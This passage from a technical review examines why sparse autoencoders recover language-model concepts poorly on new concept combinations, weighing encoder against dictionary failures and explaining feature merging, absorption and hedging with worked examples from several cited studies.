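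Reading concept 1 alone is much easier, because only nine other concepts interfere with it in any one input. Projecting an activation onto concept 1's true direction gives z₁ plus interference with a standard deviation of about √(3/d). Thresholding this value at 0.5 would give the right label about 80% of the time in 47 dimensions and 88% in 139. So the label becomes easier to read linearly as the number of concepts grows, because d grows too while the number of interfering concepts stays at nine. This is Vompa's point about typical combinations in another form. It may also partly explain why the linear probe scored 0.68 in the data sweep, with 47 dimensions, and 0.83 in the sweep over problem size.

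The trained probe scores 0.68, well below the 0.8 that this simple projection would give, most likely because of the reversed association. If so, most of the probe's errors should be missed positives, as in the three-concept example, but the paper does not report missed positives and false positives separately for this experiment.

### Much of the SAE failure is present before the shift

The SAEs plateau at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5 on the ID test, where data is drawn the same way as the training data. Since their codes already match the concepts poorly there, a poor score on the OOD test may have nothing to do with new combinations. Only the further drop from the ID test to the OOD test can count as compositional failure.

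Barin-Pacela and colleagues do report such a drop. They describe the SAEs' gap between the two tests as persistent and large on every measure and plot it, but they don't state its size in their discussion. In the abstract of the conference version, they claim "near-zero gaps" in accuracy for per-sample inference. At large sizes, DL-FISTA's codes are about equally poor on both tests. Poor codes therefore don't always produce a gap, which makes the SAEs' gap harder to dismiss as a side effect of their poor codes.

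MCC is not well suited to measuring that gap. With m concepts, the split withholds about m/2 of the m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 1% at 100 concepts, and every withheld pair includes concept 1. The other nine concepts in an OOD input have all appeared with one another in training, but MCC gives each of them the same weight as concept 1. The remaining first-half concepts never appear in OOD inputs, so no feature can correlate with them there, and OOD and ID scores therefore average over different concepts. Accuracy and AUC measure the gap better because they concern concept 1 alone.

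The oracle's scores can help show whether the two tests are equally hard. Its MCC is at least 0.95 in the ID results for the size sweep, but the paper's conclusion puts its OOD recovery at 0.83 or more. These lower bounds may come from different settings. If the oracle does score lower on the OOD test, the cause cannot be anything it learned in training, because it did not learn its codes from data. Some of the SAEs' drop could then have the same cause.

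What "in-distribution" means also depends on the number of concepts. An input with 10 active concepts contains 45 pairs, so 5,000 training inputs contain 225,000 pairs, counting repeats. With 100 concepts, that is enough to show each possible pair about 45 times on average. With 10,000 concepts, there are about 50 million possible pairs, and the training set can include fewer than 0.5% of them, so nearly every pair in the ID test is new too. The OOD test still differs at that scale because the training data systematically link second-half concepts to the absence of concept 1.

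### Different shares of positive labels

Every OOD input contains concept 1, so half of those inputs are positive. Only some ID inputs contain concept 1, and the share of positives is half the fraction that contain it. The paper does not give this fraction, and according to *Data Generation*, the function that creates the data has no setting for it.

Suppose concept 1 is present in half of the ID inputs, so that a quarter of all ID inputs are positive. If a feature detects whether concept 1 is present but not how strong it is, the best rule based on that feature is 75% accurate on the ID test and 50% accurate on the OOD test. The feature detects concept 1 perfectly in both tests, including in the new combinations, so the 25-point drop involves no compositional failure.

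Switching to AUC would remove the effect of the changing share of positives, but the negatives also differ between the ID and OOD tests. Two thirds of the ID negatives lack concept 1 and are easy to tell from positives, while every OOD negative contains concept 1 at a strength below 0.5. This difference alone lowers the presence detector's AUC from 0.83 to 0.5.

Scoring the ID test only on inputs that contain concept 1 would remove both problems. Half of those inputs are positive, the negatives are as hard as the OOD negatives, and the two tests would differ only in which concepts appear with concept 1. The classifier's threshold would still reflect the training data, where positives are rarer, unless that data were also rebalanced.

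The problem affects comparisons between the two tests more than comparisons between methods, because every method is tested on the same OOD inputs. The oracle's 97% shows that the change in labels barely lowers accuracy when the codes are accurate. It lowers accuracy more when the codes are noisy, because a classifier that cannot determine z₁ precisely relies more on how common positives were in training. SAE codes are noisy even on the ID test, so an unknown part of their accuracy gap could come from the change in labels.

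### More concepts, but no more data

When the number of concepts rises and the training set stays at 5,000 inputs, each concept appears in fewer examples. With 10 concepts active per input, an average concept appears 500 times if there are 100 concepts, but only five times if there are 10,000. In the data sweep at 100 concepts, DL-FISTA's MCC was only about 0.5 on the smallest training set, where each concept still appeared about 10 times. It needed about 100 appearances per concept to reach 0.98. Reaching that many appearances with 10,000 concepts would take 100,000 inputs, 20 times as many as in the size sweep.

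At 5,000 concepts and above, the training loss is a more fundamental problem than noise. The dictionary has at least as many features as there are training inputs, so it can store each training activation as its own direction and reconstruct every input perfectly with one active feature. Memorising also lowers the sparsity penalty, because the ten true strengths add up to about 5 on average, while the single memorised feature needs a strength of only about 1.8, the typical length of an activation. The training loss is therefore lower for a dictionary of memorised inputs than for the true one. This doesn't show whether DL-FISTA or the SAEs ended up near such a dictionary, but a method that minimised the loss perfectly would still fail to find the concepts.

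MCC also becomes unreliable with so few examples. If the test set is about as large as the training set, each concept is active in about five test inputs. An unrelated feature that is also active five times, and overlaps with the concept once, correlates with it at about 0.2. With 10,000 features to choose from, the matching step can pair almost any concept with such a feature, so DL-FISTA's MCC of about 0.3 at 10,000 concepts may be little better than chance.

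Barin-Pacela and colleagues read the decline of DL-FISTA as a sign that dictionary learning is the main obstacle at scale. The experiment supports only the claim that dictionary learning fails when the number of concepts grows while the amount of data stays fixed. Increasing both together could show whether the number of concepts or the shortage of data is responsible, but it would take more computing time. Even with 5,000 inputs, DL-FISTA took up to 6,000 seconds on the largest problems, although it was about as fast as the SAEs on problems with up to 1,000 concepts.

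None of this affects the oracle, which receives the true dictionary. It also doesn't explain the SAEs' low MCC at 100 concepts. Their MCC did not rise much above 0.45 there, even with 100,000 inputs, where each concept appeared about 10,000 times.

### Sparse autoencoders that were hardly sparse

In the smaller problems, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their features on a typical input. With 100 features and 10 true concepts, support precision could therefore be at most 0.11, and it was about 0.1. Recall was high only because nearly all the features were active.

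A ReLU unit that is almost always active behaves almost like a linear unit. An encoder made of such units is close to a linear map of the activations, so its codes contain the same interference that limits linear readout from the activations. A probe would probably not do much better on the codes than on the activations.

The SAEs' training settings probably contributed. Their sparsity penalty had a weight of 0.0001, against 0.1 for FISTA. The authors describe this as a thousandfold mismatch, though the two weights may not be directly comparable because they belong to different training procedures. To check whether the mismatch mattered, they varied FISTA's weight from 0.001 to 2. They do not report varying the SAEs' weight, which would show whether a better-tuned ReLU SAE recovers the concepts. Users of SAEs on language models normally tune this weight, since a code with most of its features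 active is useless for interpretation.

At 5,000 concepts, the codes were much sparser but no more accurate. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 features, and about one was correct. The JumpReLU SAE activated about 300, and one or two were correct. Data were so scarce at that size that these results are weak evidence about the encoders themselves.

The objection does not apply to the Top-K SAE, because it activates about the right number of features. With 100 concepts, about half of the features it activated were correct. It also had ample data at that size, so it is the fairest test of an SAE in these experiments. Its MCC still levelled off far below DL-FISTA's 0.98.

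## Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

When an SAE's codes match the concepts poorly, the encoder, the dictionary or both may be at fault. If only the encoder is at fault, researchers can keep the dictionary and compute the codes with a solver such as FISTA. A solver can't fix a bad dictionary because it would still use the wrong directions, so researchers would have to learn new ones.

### Why a one-step encoder cannot be exact

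*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) gives a theorem that is evidence that the encoder is at fault. The theorem covers inputs with up to k active concepts, where k is at least 2, and a matrix A that satisfies the restricted isometry property. Under these conditions, a per-sample solver can recover the concepts. According to the theorem, a standard SAE encoder, which applies one linear map and then a nonlinearity, cannot match this recovery when there are more concepts than dimensions, so its amortisation gap is never zero.

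For a ReLU encoder and non-negative strengths, a short argument shows why. Write gᵢⱼ for the amount that one unit of concept j adds to the reading for feature i before the ReLU. When concepts i and j are both present and no others are, the reading is

gᵢᵢzᵢ + gᵢⱼzⱼ + eᵢ

where eᵢ is the encoder's offset. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so the feature equals zᵢ at all strengths only if gᵢᵢ = 1, gᵢⱼ = 0 and eᵢ = 0. If any two concepts can occur together, the same holds for every pair, and the full table of g values must be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But that table is the product EA. Activations have only d dimensions, so its rank is at most d, which is smaller than m. JumpReLU and Top-K encoders also leave the values they keep unchanged, so the argument rules out exact recovery for them too.

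The same argument shows how a missing pair causes errors. If concepts i and j never occur together in training, a negative gᵢⱼ works just as well as zero, because ReLU removes it whenever j appears without i. For this reason, concept 3's value of −1/2 in the three-concept example was harmless in training and caused errors only on the new pair.

Each feature has only d encoder weights, enough to cancel at most d − 1 other concepts exactly. In the synthetic problems with 100 concepts and 47 dimensions, the feature for concept 1 could cancel 46 others. Concept 1 has 49 partners in training, three too many for exact recovery. The OOD test pairs it with 50 new partners, which the encoder was not trained to cancel.

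The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, so an encoder can fail to meet the exact requirement and still be good enough for most purposes. Earlier proofs show that ReLU autoencoders can recover concepts under particular distributions or from a good starting point. O'Neill and colleagues argue that these proofs don't contradict their own result, which covers every sparse input.

### Better encoders on small problems

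O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap using synthetic data with 16 concepts, 3 active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They compared the SAE's encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has at least one hidden layer, and with per-sample methods.

In one experiment, the SAE's encoder and MLP encoders were trained directly on the true codes, so a bad dictionary cannot explain the difference in their results. The largest MLP reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. The gap was larger in a bigger problem with 1,000 concepts, 200 dimensions and 500,000 examples.

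Another experiment fixed the dictionary at the true one and trained the encoders only to reconstruct activations. The MLP's MCC was nearly 10% higher than the SAE's. A per-sample search that started from the SAE's codes did best.

The result changed when the methods had to learn the dictionary too. The SAE, the MLP and a per-sample search on the SAE's dictionary all had similar MCCs. Sparse coding, which solved for codes throughout training and so learned a different dictionary, scored more than 10% higher. Computing codes better therefore helped a great deal with the true dictionary but very little with the SAE's learned dictionary.

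The synthetic data may favour the sparse-coding solvers over the SAE. The paper draws strengths from a normal distribution, so half of them are negative, and its sparse-coding objective allows negative codes. If the synthetic SAE used a ReLU, as the paper's language-model SAE does, it could not produce negative codes. An MLP that ends in a ReLU can't produce them either, so its lead over the SAE is cleaner evidence against the one-step encoder.

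O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on activations from GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text. They had GPT-4o write an explanation for each of 500 features per method, then tested whether a second copy of GPT-4o could use the explanation to predict where the feature was active. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for both the SAE and the per-sample method. The paper attributes the per-sample method's score to poor tuning. These scores measure how easy features are to explain, not whether they match concepts the model uses.

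None of these experiments withholds a combination, so they test only ID recovery.

### Swapping the encoder while keeping the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a similar test on data with withheld combinations. They froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and computed codes with the SAE's own encoder, with FISTA starting from zeros, and with FISTA starting from the encoder's code. They compared the results with DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary.

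With 10 active concepts and 5,000 training inputs, all three ways of using the SAE's dictionary gave an MCC of about 0.15 to 0.4, while DL-FISTA scored about 0.75 to 0.95. DL-FISTA and FISTA on the frozen dictionary both use FISTA to compute the codes, so the difference between them must come mainly from the dictionary. On the OOD test, the swap gave no consistent gain in probe accuracy, although it modestly raised the single-feature AUC for the Top-K and JumpReLU SAEs.

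Starting FISTA from the encoder's code mainly checks whether the solver has converged. After 100 rounds, both starting points gave the same MCC, so the low scores don't come from stopping too early.

The learned directions are evidence that the dictionary is at fault. With 100 concepts, DL-FISTA's directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones, while most SAEs levelled off lower. Across SAE types, the similarity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. The lengths of the directions were about right, and replacing them with the true lengths didn't improve the MCC. With 5,000 concepts, there was too little data for a useful comparison.

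Barin-Pacela and colleagues also checked whether they had given FISTA the wrong sparsity penalty. Their swap experiments used λ = 0.1, but when they varied λ from 0.001 to 2, FISTA on the frozen dictionaries usually did best at about 0.5. With 5,000 concepts, it reached an MCC of about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the SAE's encoder. They call this gain modest, since the oracle reaches about 0.95. But it means the main comparison, at λ = 0.1, understates how well a solver can do with an SAE's dictionary.

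The evidence on support is harder to interpret. With 5,000 concepts, the Top-K SAE's support precision was only 3%, meaning that only 3% of the features it activated were correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat support precision as a measure of the encoder, but they match features to concepts by comparing dictionary directions. If those directions are wrong, even a perfect solver for that dictionary will appear to choose the wrong features.

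They also kept each SAE's choice of active features and recalculated the strengths by least squares. This lowered the MCC, which they take as confirmation that the encoder had chosen the wrong features. That inference is weak for the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. The compressed-sensing formula gives about 124 dimensions for this problem. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 features, so least squares had almost as many unknowns as equations, which can greatly amplify small errors in the directions. The JumpReLU SAE activated about 300 features, more than the number of dimensions, so infinitely many sets of strengths would fit each activation perfectly.

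### The Top-K exception

However, in the 100-concept problem, where data were ample, the Top-K SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but only 49% of the features it activated were correct. By Barin-Pacela and colleagues' rule, good directions with poor codes mean that the encoder is failing.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues report an OOD MCC of about 0.87 for the Top-K dictionary, presumably with codes from FISTA rather than the SAE's own encoder. In the sweep over training data, that encoder levelled off at no more than about 0.45 on the ID test. Five rounds of further dictionary learning raised the MCC from 0.87 to 0.94. Based on these figures, most of the improvement seems to have come from replacing the encoder rather than improving the dictionary, though the comparison is rough because the encoder's score comes from a different test.

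The same experiment shows that even the worse SAE dictionaries contain useful information. DL-FISTA needed about 20 to 50 fewer rounds of learning when it started from a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary than when it started from a random one, and it reached the same final MCC either way. A random dictionary began at an MCC of 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94, which the Top-K dictionary reached in five.

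It is unclear whether the exception holds for larger problems, because the paper contradicts itself. According to its discussion section, the Top-K SAE's advantage vanishes with 5,000 concepts, which fits the 3% support precision. But according to two figure captions, its cosine similarity stays above 0.9 and its support precision stays near 0.5 at every size.

### Conflicting accounts of the same work

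Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame different components in different published accounts of these experiments. In the abstract for the conference proceedings, dated August 2026, they say that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources" and that per-sample inference substantially improves OOD performance, even with a dictionary learned by an SAE. In the preprint, they call dictionary learning the "binding constraint" and say that swapping the encoder for FISTA does not close the gap. They also blame the dictionary in the abstract on the ICML conference site and in the overview of their code.

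Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the preprint as a slightly updated version of the published paper, which would make its conclusion the later one. But in its corrigendum they list only presentation fixes to one table and say these leave the original claims and conclusions unchanged. They don't mention the different explanation in the proceedings, so the corrigendum doesn't show which one they regard as final.

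The preprint also contradicts itself. Its main text says the swap doesn't meaningfully improve recovery, but an appendix on problem size says FISTA on the frozen dictionary consistently improves on the SAE, especially on OOD measures. Another appendix still calls the encoder the bottleneck.

Some of this conflict comes from wording. A swap can improve every score and still leave most of the gap to DL-FISTA. That would reconcile "consistently improves" with "does not close the gap", but it would still conflict with the claim that amortisation outweighs every other source of error.

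The dictionary and the encoder may also cause different failures. A bad dictionary can produce poor codes for familiar combinations without producing worse ones for new combinations, as DL-FISTA's similar ID and OOD scores on the largest problems show. It is easier to see why an encoder fitted to familiar combinations would do worse on new ones. If the swap does help most on OOD measures, as the appendix says, the encoder may cause much of the drop from ID to OOD scores, even where the dictionary limits the overall score. Checking this would require the ID and OOD scores before and after the swap, for each type of SAE, on the same inputs.

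### The benefit of a solver depends on the dictionary

An independent experiment explains much of the disagreement about the swap. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated activations with 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active concepts. They trained SAEs on a million inputs, then froze the dictionaries and recomputed the codes with FISTA. The table shows their results when all concepts were equally common.

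| SAE | Concepts | Cosine similarity of dictionary | MCC with SAE encoder | MCC with FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU | 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| Top-K | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| Top-K | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| Top-K | 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
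| Top-K | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

FISTA removed most of the remaining error when the dictionary was nearly correct, but made almost no difference when the dictionary was bad. Researchers will therefore blame the encoder if they test mainly good dictionaries, and the dictionary if they test mainly bad ones.

Reconstruction quality doesn't reliably show whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault. For the Top-K SAE with 12,288 concepts, FISTA raised the share of variance explained from 40% to 42%, but the MCC stayed at 0.023.

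The results also support the suspicion that poor tuning hurt Barin-Pacela and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, which activated about 90% of their features on smaller problems. The ReLU SAE that Choi and colleagues trained on 3,072 concepts activated about 67 features, or 2%, and learned a nearly correct dictionary. When almost every feature is active, training does little to favor the true directions over mixtures of them, because mixtures can reconstruct the activations just as well.

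The problems also differ in how many more dimensions the activations have than recovery needs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues usually gave activations only about as many as recovery needs. By the same formula, Choi and colleagues' smallest problem needs 472 dimensions and their largest needs 639, and both have 768. Their SAE dictionaries got worse as this surplus shrank from 63% of the required number to 20%. But the number of concepts also quadrupled and each concept became rarer, so the experiment can't separate these possible causes.

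Choi and colleagues choose concepts independently and don't withhold any combinations. Almost every test input has about 60 concepts whose exact combination never occurred in training, but each pair of concepts appears together about 380 times in the smallest problem and about 24 times in the largest. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' split, the presence of second-half concepts reliably indicates that concept 1 is absent. Choi and colleagues' data has no such relationship between concepts, so the table is strong evidence about ID recovery but only indirect evidence about compositional shifts.

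### How a weak encoder can spoil the dictionary

The choice between encoder and dictionary is less clear-cut than the swap experiments suggest, because an SAE learns the two together. In each training step, feature j's direction changes in proportion to

hⱼ(y − ŷ),

the feature's strength times the reconstruction error. If the encoder wrongly activates a feature, that feature's direction moves to account for concepts it should have nothing to do with.

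In the earlier example with concepts P and Q, the wrong dictionary reconstructs activations best from the encoder's mixed codes, so training the decoder for longer would not correct the dictionary. Replacing the encoder after training would not help either, because the dictionary would already be wrong.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues make a similar point in the preprint's introduction, where they describe the bottleneck as "not amortisation of inference but amortisation of dictionary learning". This claim is more careful than the one in their abstract, which says that SAE failure is not an amortisation problem. It also fits O'Neill and colleagues' results. When they trained everything from scratch, the MLP's dictionary matched the true one about 10% better than the SAE's, even though both used the same kind of decoder.

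Choi and colleagues designed a method called Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL) around this idea. It has no learned encoder. For each batch of activations, it does the following:

1. FISTA finds non-negative codes using the current dictionary.
2. A second optimisation keeps the same active features but recalculates their strengths without the sparsity penalty.
3. A gradient step improves the dictionary while the codes stay fixed.

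The second step corrects a bias in FISTA, whose penalty reduces a concept's estimated strength even when FISTA has chosen the right feature. For example, if an input contains one concept at strength 1, its direction has length 1 and λ is 0.1, FISTA estimates a strength of 0.9. The dictionary update also penalises features that have very similar directions and are active on the same input, which discourages several features from learning the same concept.

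Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on four problem sizes, each with four levels of imbalance in how common the concepts were. It recovered the dictionary and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with 12,288 concepts. Dictionary learning can therefore work with more concepts than the 10,000 at which DL-FISTA failed. ConSDL had a million training inputs, compared with 5,000 for DL-FISTA, so lack of data is a likely reason for DL-FISTA's failure. However, the methods and problems also differ in other ways, and this comparison can't show how much each difference matters.

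In real models, the true concepts are unknown, so Choi and colleagues measured whether independent training runs learned the same features. Across four vision and language settings, ConSDL's dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent than the average of six types of SAE, and its codes were 35.9% more consistent. In the synthetic tests, methods that were more consistent also recovered the concepts better, with correlations of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. Consistency is still indirect evidence, because every run might learn the same single feature for two concepts that almost always occur together.

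### Flexible inference can fit noise

A more powerful way of computing codes can also make features worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*SynthSAEBench*, 2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Some concepts are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific concept such as "golden retriever" can be present only if a broader one such as "dog" is. They gave the SAEs 4,096 features because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts.

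One of the SAEs uses *matching pursuit*, a greedy form of per-sample inference. It finds the feature whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats the search on what is left. Subtracting each contribution before the next search reduces double counting when directions overlap, which a one-step encoder can't do.

However, an early choice can distort later ones. Suppose an input contains two concepts with strengths 1 and 0.8, and their directions have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5. Matching pursuit picks concept 1 first and gives it a strength of 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, then gives concept 2 a strength of 0.6. FISTA could correct both strengths in later rounds, apart from a little shrinkage. The version of matching pursuit in *SynthSAEBench* can add to a feature's strength by choosing it again, but here neither direction has a positive dot product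 with the remainder. It will therefore probably choose a feature for an absent concept next, because that feature's direction happens to fit the remainder.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better without learning the true features. They attribute this to "superposition noise", the small accidental overlaps between directions. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations poorly, but their directions matched the true ones best. These SAEs train nested groups of features so that each group can reconstruct the activation by itself.

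Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that more expressive encoders can easily overfit, which may explain why SAEs with simple encoders are hard to beat in practice despite O'Neill and colleagues' theorem. The result doesn't necessarily apply to FISTA, which can revise its choices. Choi and colleagues' more favourable results come from synthetic tests in which the dictionary had one feature for every true concept. In *SynthSAEBench*, at least three quarters of the concepts have no feature of their own, which leaves more for a flexible search to fit with the wrong features. ConSDL's near-perfect recovery doesn't show how well it would work with a dictionary that is too small.

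*SynthSAEBench* also measures recovery on data from the same distribution as the training data, but its generator could produce a compositional shift. In the standard benchmark, sibling concepts in a hierarchy, such as "dog" and "bird", never occur together. Letting them occur together only in the test data would create combinations absent from training.

### Replacing SAE encoders in practice

LISTA is a compromise between an iterative solver and a one-step encoder. It is a neural network whose layers work like the solver's rounds but use learned weights. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 10 to 20 layers can match the quality of more than 100 rounds. LISTA can revise a feature's strength from one layer to the next, which a standard SAE encoder can't do. But its weights still depend on the combinations in its training data, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues don't list it among the methods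 in their experiments, so it is unknown whether it would handle new combinations better than an SAE.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran DL-FISTA on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with a dictionary of 16,384 features. They trained probes on the codes for eight text-classification datasets. Average accuracy was 95.8% for DL-FISTA, 94.6% for a Top-K SAE and 95.6% for probes on the raw activations. DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. Per-sample inference is therefore practical at this size, but it improved average accuracy over the raw activations by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

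The Gemma tests are in-distribution, so they can't show whether DL-FISTA would keep its small lead on a new combination of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that withholds known combinations.

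## Concepts that usually appear together get merged or split

Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute most of the SAE's poor recovery on data where most concepts occur together only by chance to wrong dictionary directions. In natural text, some concepts regularly occur together. Christmas usually comes with winter, and every golden retriever is a dog. An SAE trained on such text can reach a lower loss with features that don't match the concepts. In the worked examples below, the network encodes every input as the sum of its concepts' directions, and any missing combination is absent only from the data used to train the SAE and the probe.

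### Two concepts that always appear together

Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂, each of length 1. In the SAE's training data they always appear together, each at strength 1, and contribute a₁ + a₂ to the activation. An SAE with one feature per concept gives them the code (1, 1), which adds 2 to the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute strengths. The SAE could instead use one merged feature with the unit direction (a₁ + a₂)/√2, which needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the merged feature adds less to the penalty and leaves a feature free for something else.

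Now suppose concept 1 appears alone, which is a new support made of a familiar concept. The merged feature responds at 0.71 and rebuilds (a₁ + a₂)/2. This recovers half of the activation's squared length and leaves the other half as error. The reconstruction also contains concept 2 at half strength, although concept 2 is absent. A per-sample solver can't do better with this feature, because no other strength gives a smaller error.

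A probe that reads the merged feature is also unreliable when concept 1 appears alone. In training, the feature is always at 0 or 1.41, so a threshold halfway between them is 0.71, the same value that concept 1 produces alone. Whether the probe detects anything then depends on a little noise, and the feature's strength can't show which of the two concepts activated it.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* notes that two concepts that always occur together cannot be disentangled, so no method could have learned the two directions from this training data. An SAE might also merge concepts that its training data would allow it to separate, which would be more worrying.

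### Merging when the data could separate the concepts

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. Each input works like an object with one of two colours and one of two shapes, and all four pairs are equally common. A small network compresses these four concepts into two dimensions. It stores the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. Both the network and the SAE are trained on all four pairs, so the experiment doesn't test new combinations.

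The SAEs mostly learned features for pairs, such as "red triangle", instead of features for single colours and shapes. When the colour and shape in an input had equal strengths, only one of five training runs found even one true concept. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. Changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty didn't reliably help.

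Anders and colleagues then included inputs with only a colour or only a shape. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, merging largely persisted. More SAEs found the true concepts than before, but no choice of settings made them do so reliably.

They attribute the merging to the L1 penalty, following an argument by Demian Till. A rough calculation, which is not in their post, supports this when every input is a pair of concepts but not when most inputs are single concepts. The calculation assumes that the four directions have length 1, strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the SAE reconstructs everything perfectly. The table gives the average L1 penalty for each dictionary.

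| Training data | Features for single concepts | Features for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| All pairs, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% single concepts, equal strengths in pairs | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 75% single concepts, independent strengths in pairs | 0.63 | 0.77 |

When 75% of examples contain a single concept, the true dictionary has the lower penalty. If SAEs still learn pairs, the most likely reason is that training gets stuck in a worse solution. In that case, more varied data would only partly fix the problem, because it changes which dictionary is best without ensuring that training finds it.

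These pair features also cause errors that don't show up in the reconstruction. A red input with no shape activates "red triangle" and "red circle", each at 0.71 times the input's strength. The two shape directions are opposites, so they cancel and the reconstruction is perfect, even though the code includes two shapes that the input doesn't have.

Anders and colleagues tried a remedy proposed by Till, which adds a penalty for similarity between dictionary directions. It failed because the four pair directions are the four true directions rotated by 45 degrees, so the angles within each set are the same. A version that penalised absolute similarity sometimes made features collapse onto the same direction.

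Two colours and two shapes are a special case because they give four pairs and four concepts. With ten of each, there would be 100 pairs but only 20 concepts, and each pair would be much rarer than either concept in it. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to find the true concepts in that case. They leave open what happens when two particular concepts nearly always occur together.

*A Testable Theory* illustrates the opposite pressure with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person needs to describe a tree on its own. They then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the unwanted part, and having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been just as efficient.

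### A general feature that misses specific cases

Sometimes one concept implies another, but not the reverse. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, but most words that start with S are not "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show that an SAE can use this relationship to activate fewer features. Its feature for "short" includes the "starts with S" direction, and the general "starts with S" feature stays inactive on that word. They call this *feature absorption*.

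Their proof uses a number δ between 0 and 1 for the amount of absorption. Let a₁ be the direction of the general concept and a₂ that of the specific one, again perpendicular and of length 1:

h₁ = ReLU(⟨a₁ − δa₂, y⟩), with dictionary direction a₁  
h₂ = ReLU(⟨a₂, y⟩), with dictionary direction a₂ + δa₁

If only the general concept is present, the code is (1, 0). If both are present, it is (1 − δ, 1), which rebuilds

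(1 − δ)a₁ + a₂ + δa₁ = a₁ + a₂.

Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the strengths add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption. The proof allows the second dictionary direction to become longer than 1. If its length stays at 1, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. At full absorption, the specific feature is the same as the merged feature from the first example.

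Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE, a feature detects words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't activate on "short". A feature for that word activates instead, and it points partly in the "starts with S" direction. Its similarity to that direction is only about a fifth of the general feature's, but it is about five times as strong. Removing the part of the "short" feature that lies along that direction showed that the model relies on it to spell the word. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones.

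These failures occur on familiar inputs. The proof rules out the case that matters for a compositional shift, in which the specific concept appears without the general one. That can't happen with "short", but many one-way relationships are only patterns in the training text. If an SAE's training text mentions Christmas only in connection with winter, but often mentions winter without Christmas, the SAE may absorb winter into its Christmas feature.

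When Christmas in July appears for the first time, the Christmas feature activates at strength 1 and adds the winter direction to the reconstruction. This produces an error as long as the Christmas direction. The winter feature is inactive, which happens to be correct.

A probe for winter will still tend to mislabel Christmas in July as winter. In training, the winter feature was also inactive on every Christmas text, so the probe had to give weight to the Christmas feature to recognise those texts as wintry. With the true concept strengths, the probe could have detected winter in all the training texts without using Christmas.

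A few exceptions in the training data weaken absorption. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy problems, the specific concept appeared with the general one 95% of the time and without it 5% of the time. When both were present, the general feature's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 instead of becoming inactive. When the specific concept appeared alone, its feature had an activation of 0.95 and the general feature's activation was correctly 0.

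Absorption may also lessen in very large SAEs. *A Testable Theory* trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models. For some general concepts, such as starting with the letter "a", recovery got worse as the SAE grew and then improved again at the largest sizes. The drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features per input as the largest ones, so an overly strict sparsity limit may have caused much of it.

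### Too few features for the concepts

Absorption occurs when an SAE has room for both concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies the case where it has room for only one. They trained a single-feature SAE on data with two perpendicular concepts and varied how the concepts occurred together.

| How concept 2 occurs | What the single feature learns | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
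|---|---|---|
| Independently of concept 1 | Concept 1 | Not needed |
| Only with concept 1 | Concept 1 plus some of concept 2 | No |
| More often with concept 1 than without it | Concept 1 plus some of concept 2 | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Less often with concept 1 than without it | Concept 1 minus some of concept 2 | No |

They call this mixing *feature hedging*. It happens because a feature that captures two related concepts imperfectly can leave less reconstruction error than one that captures a single concept exactly.

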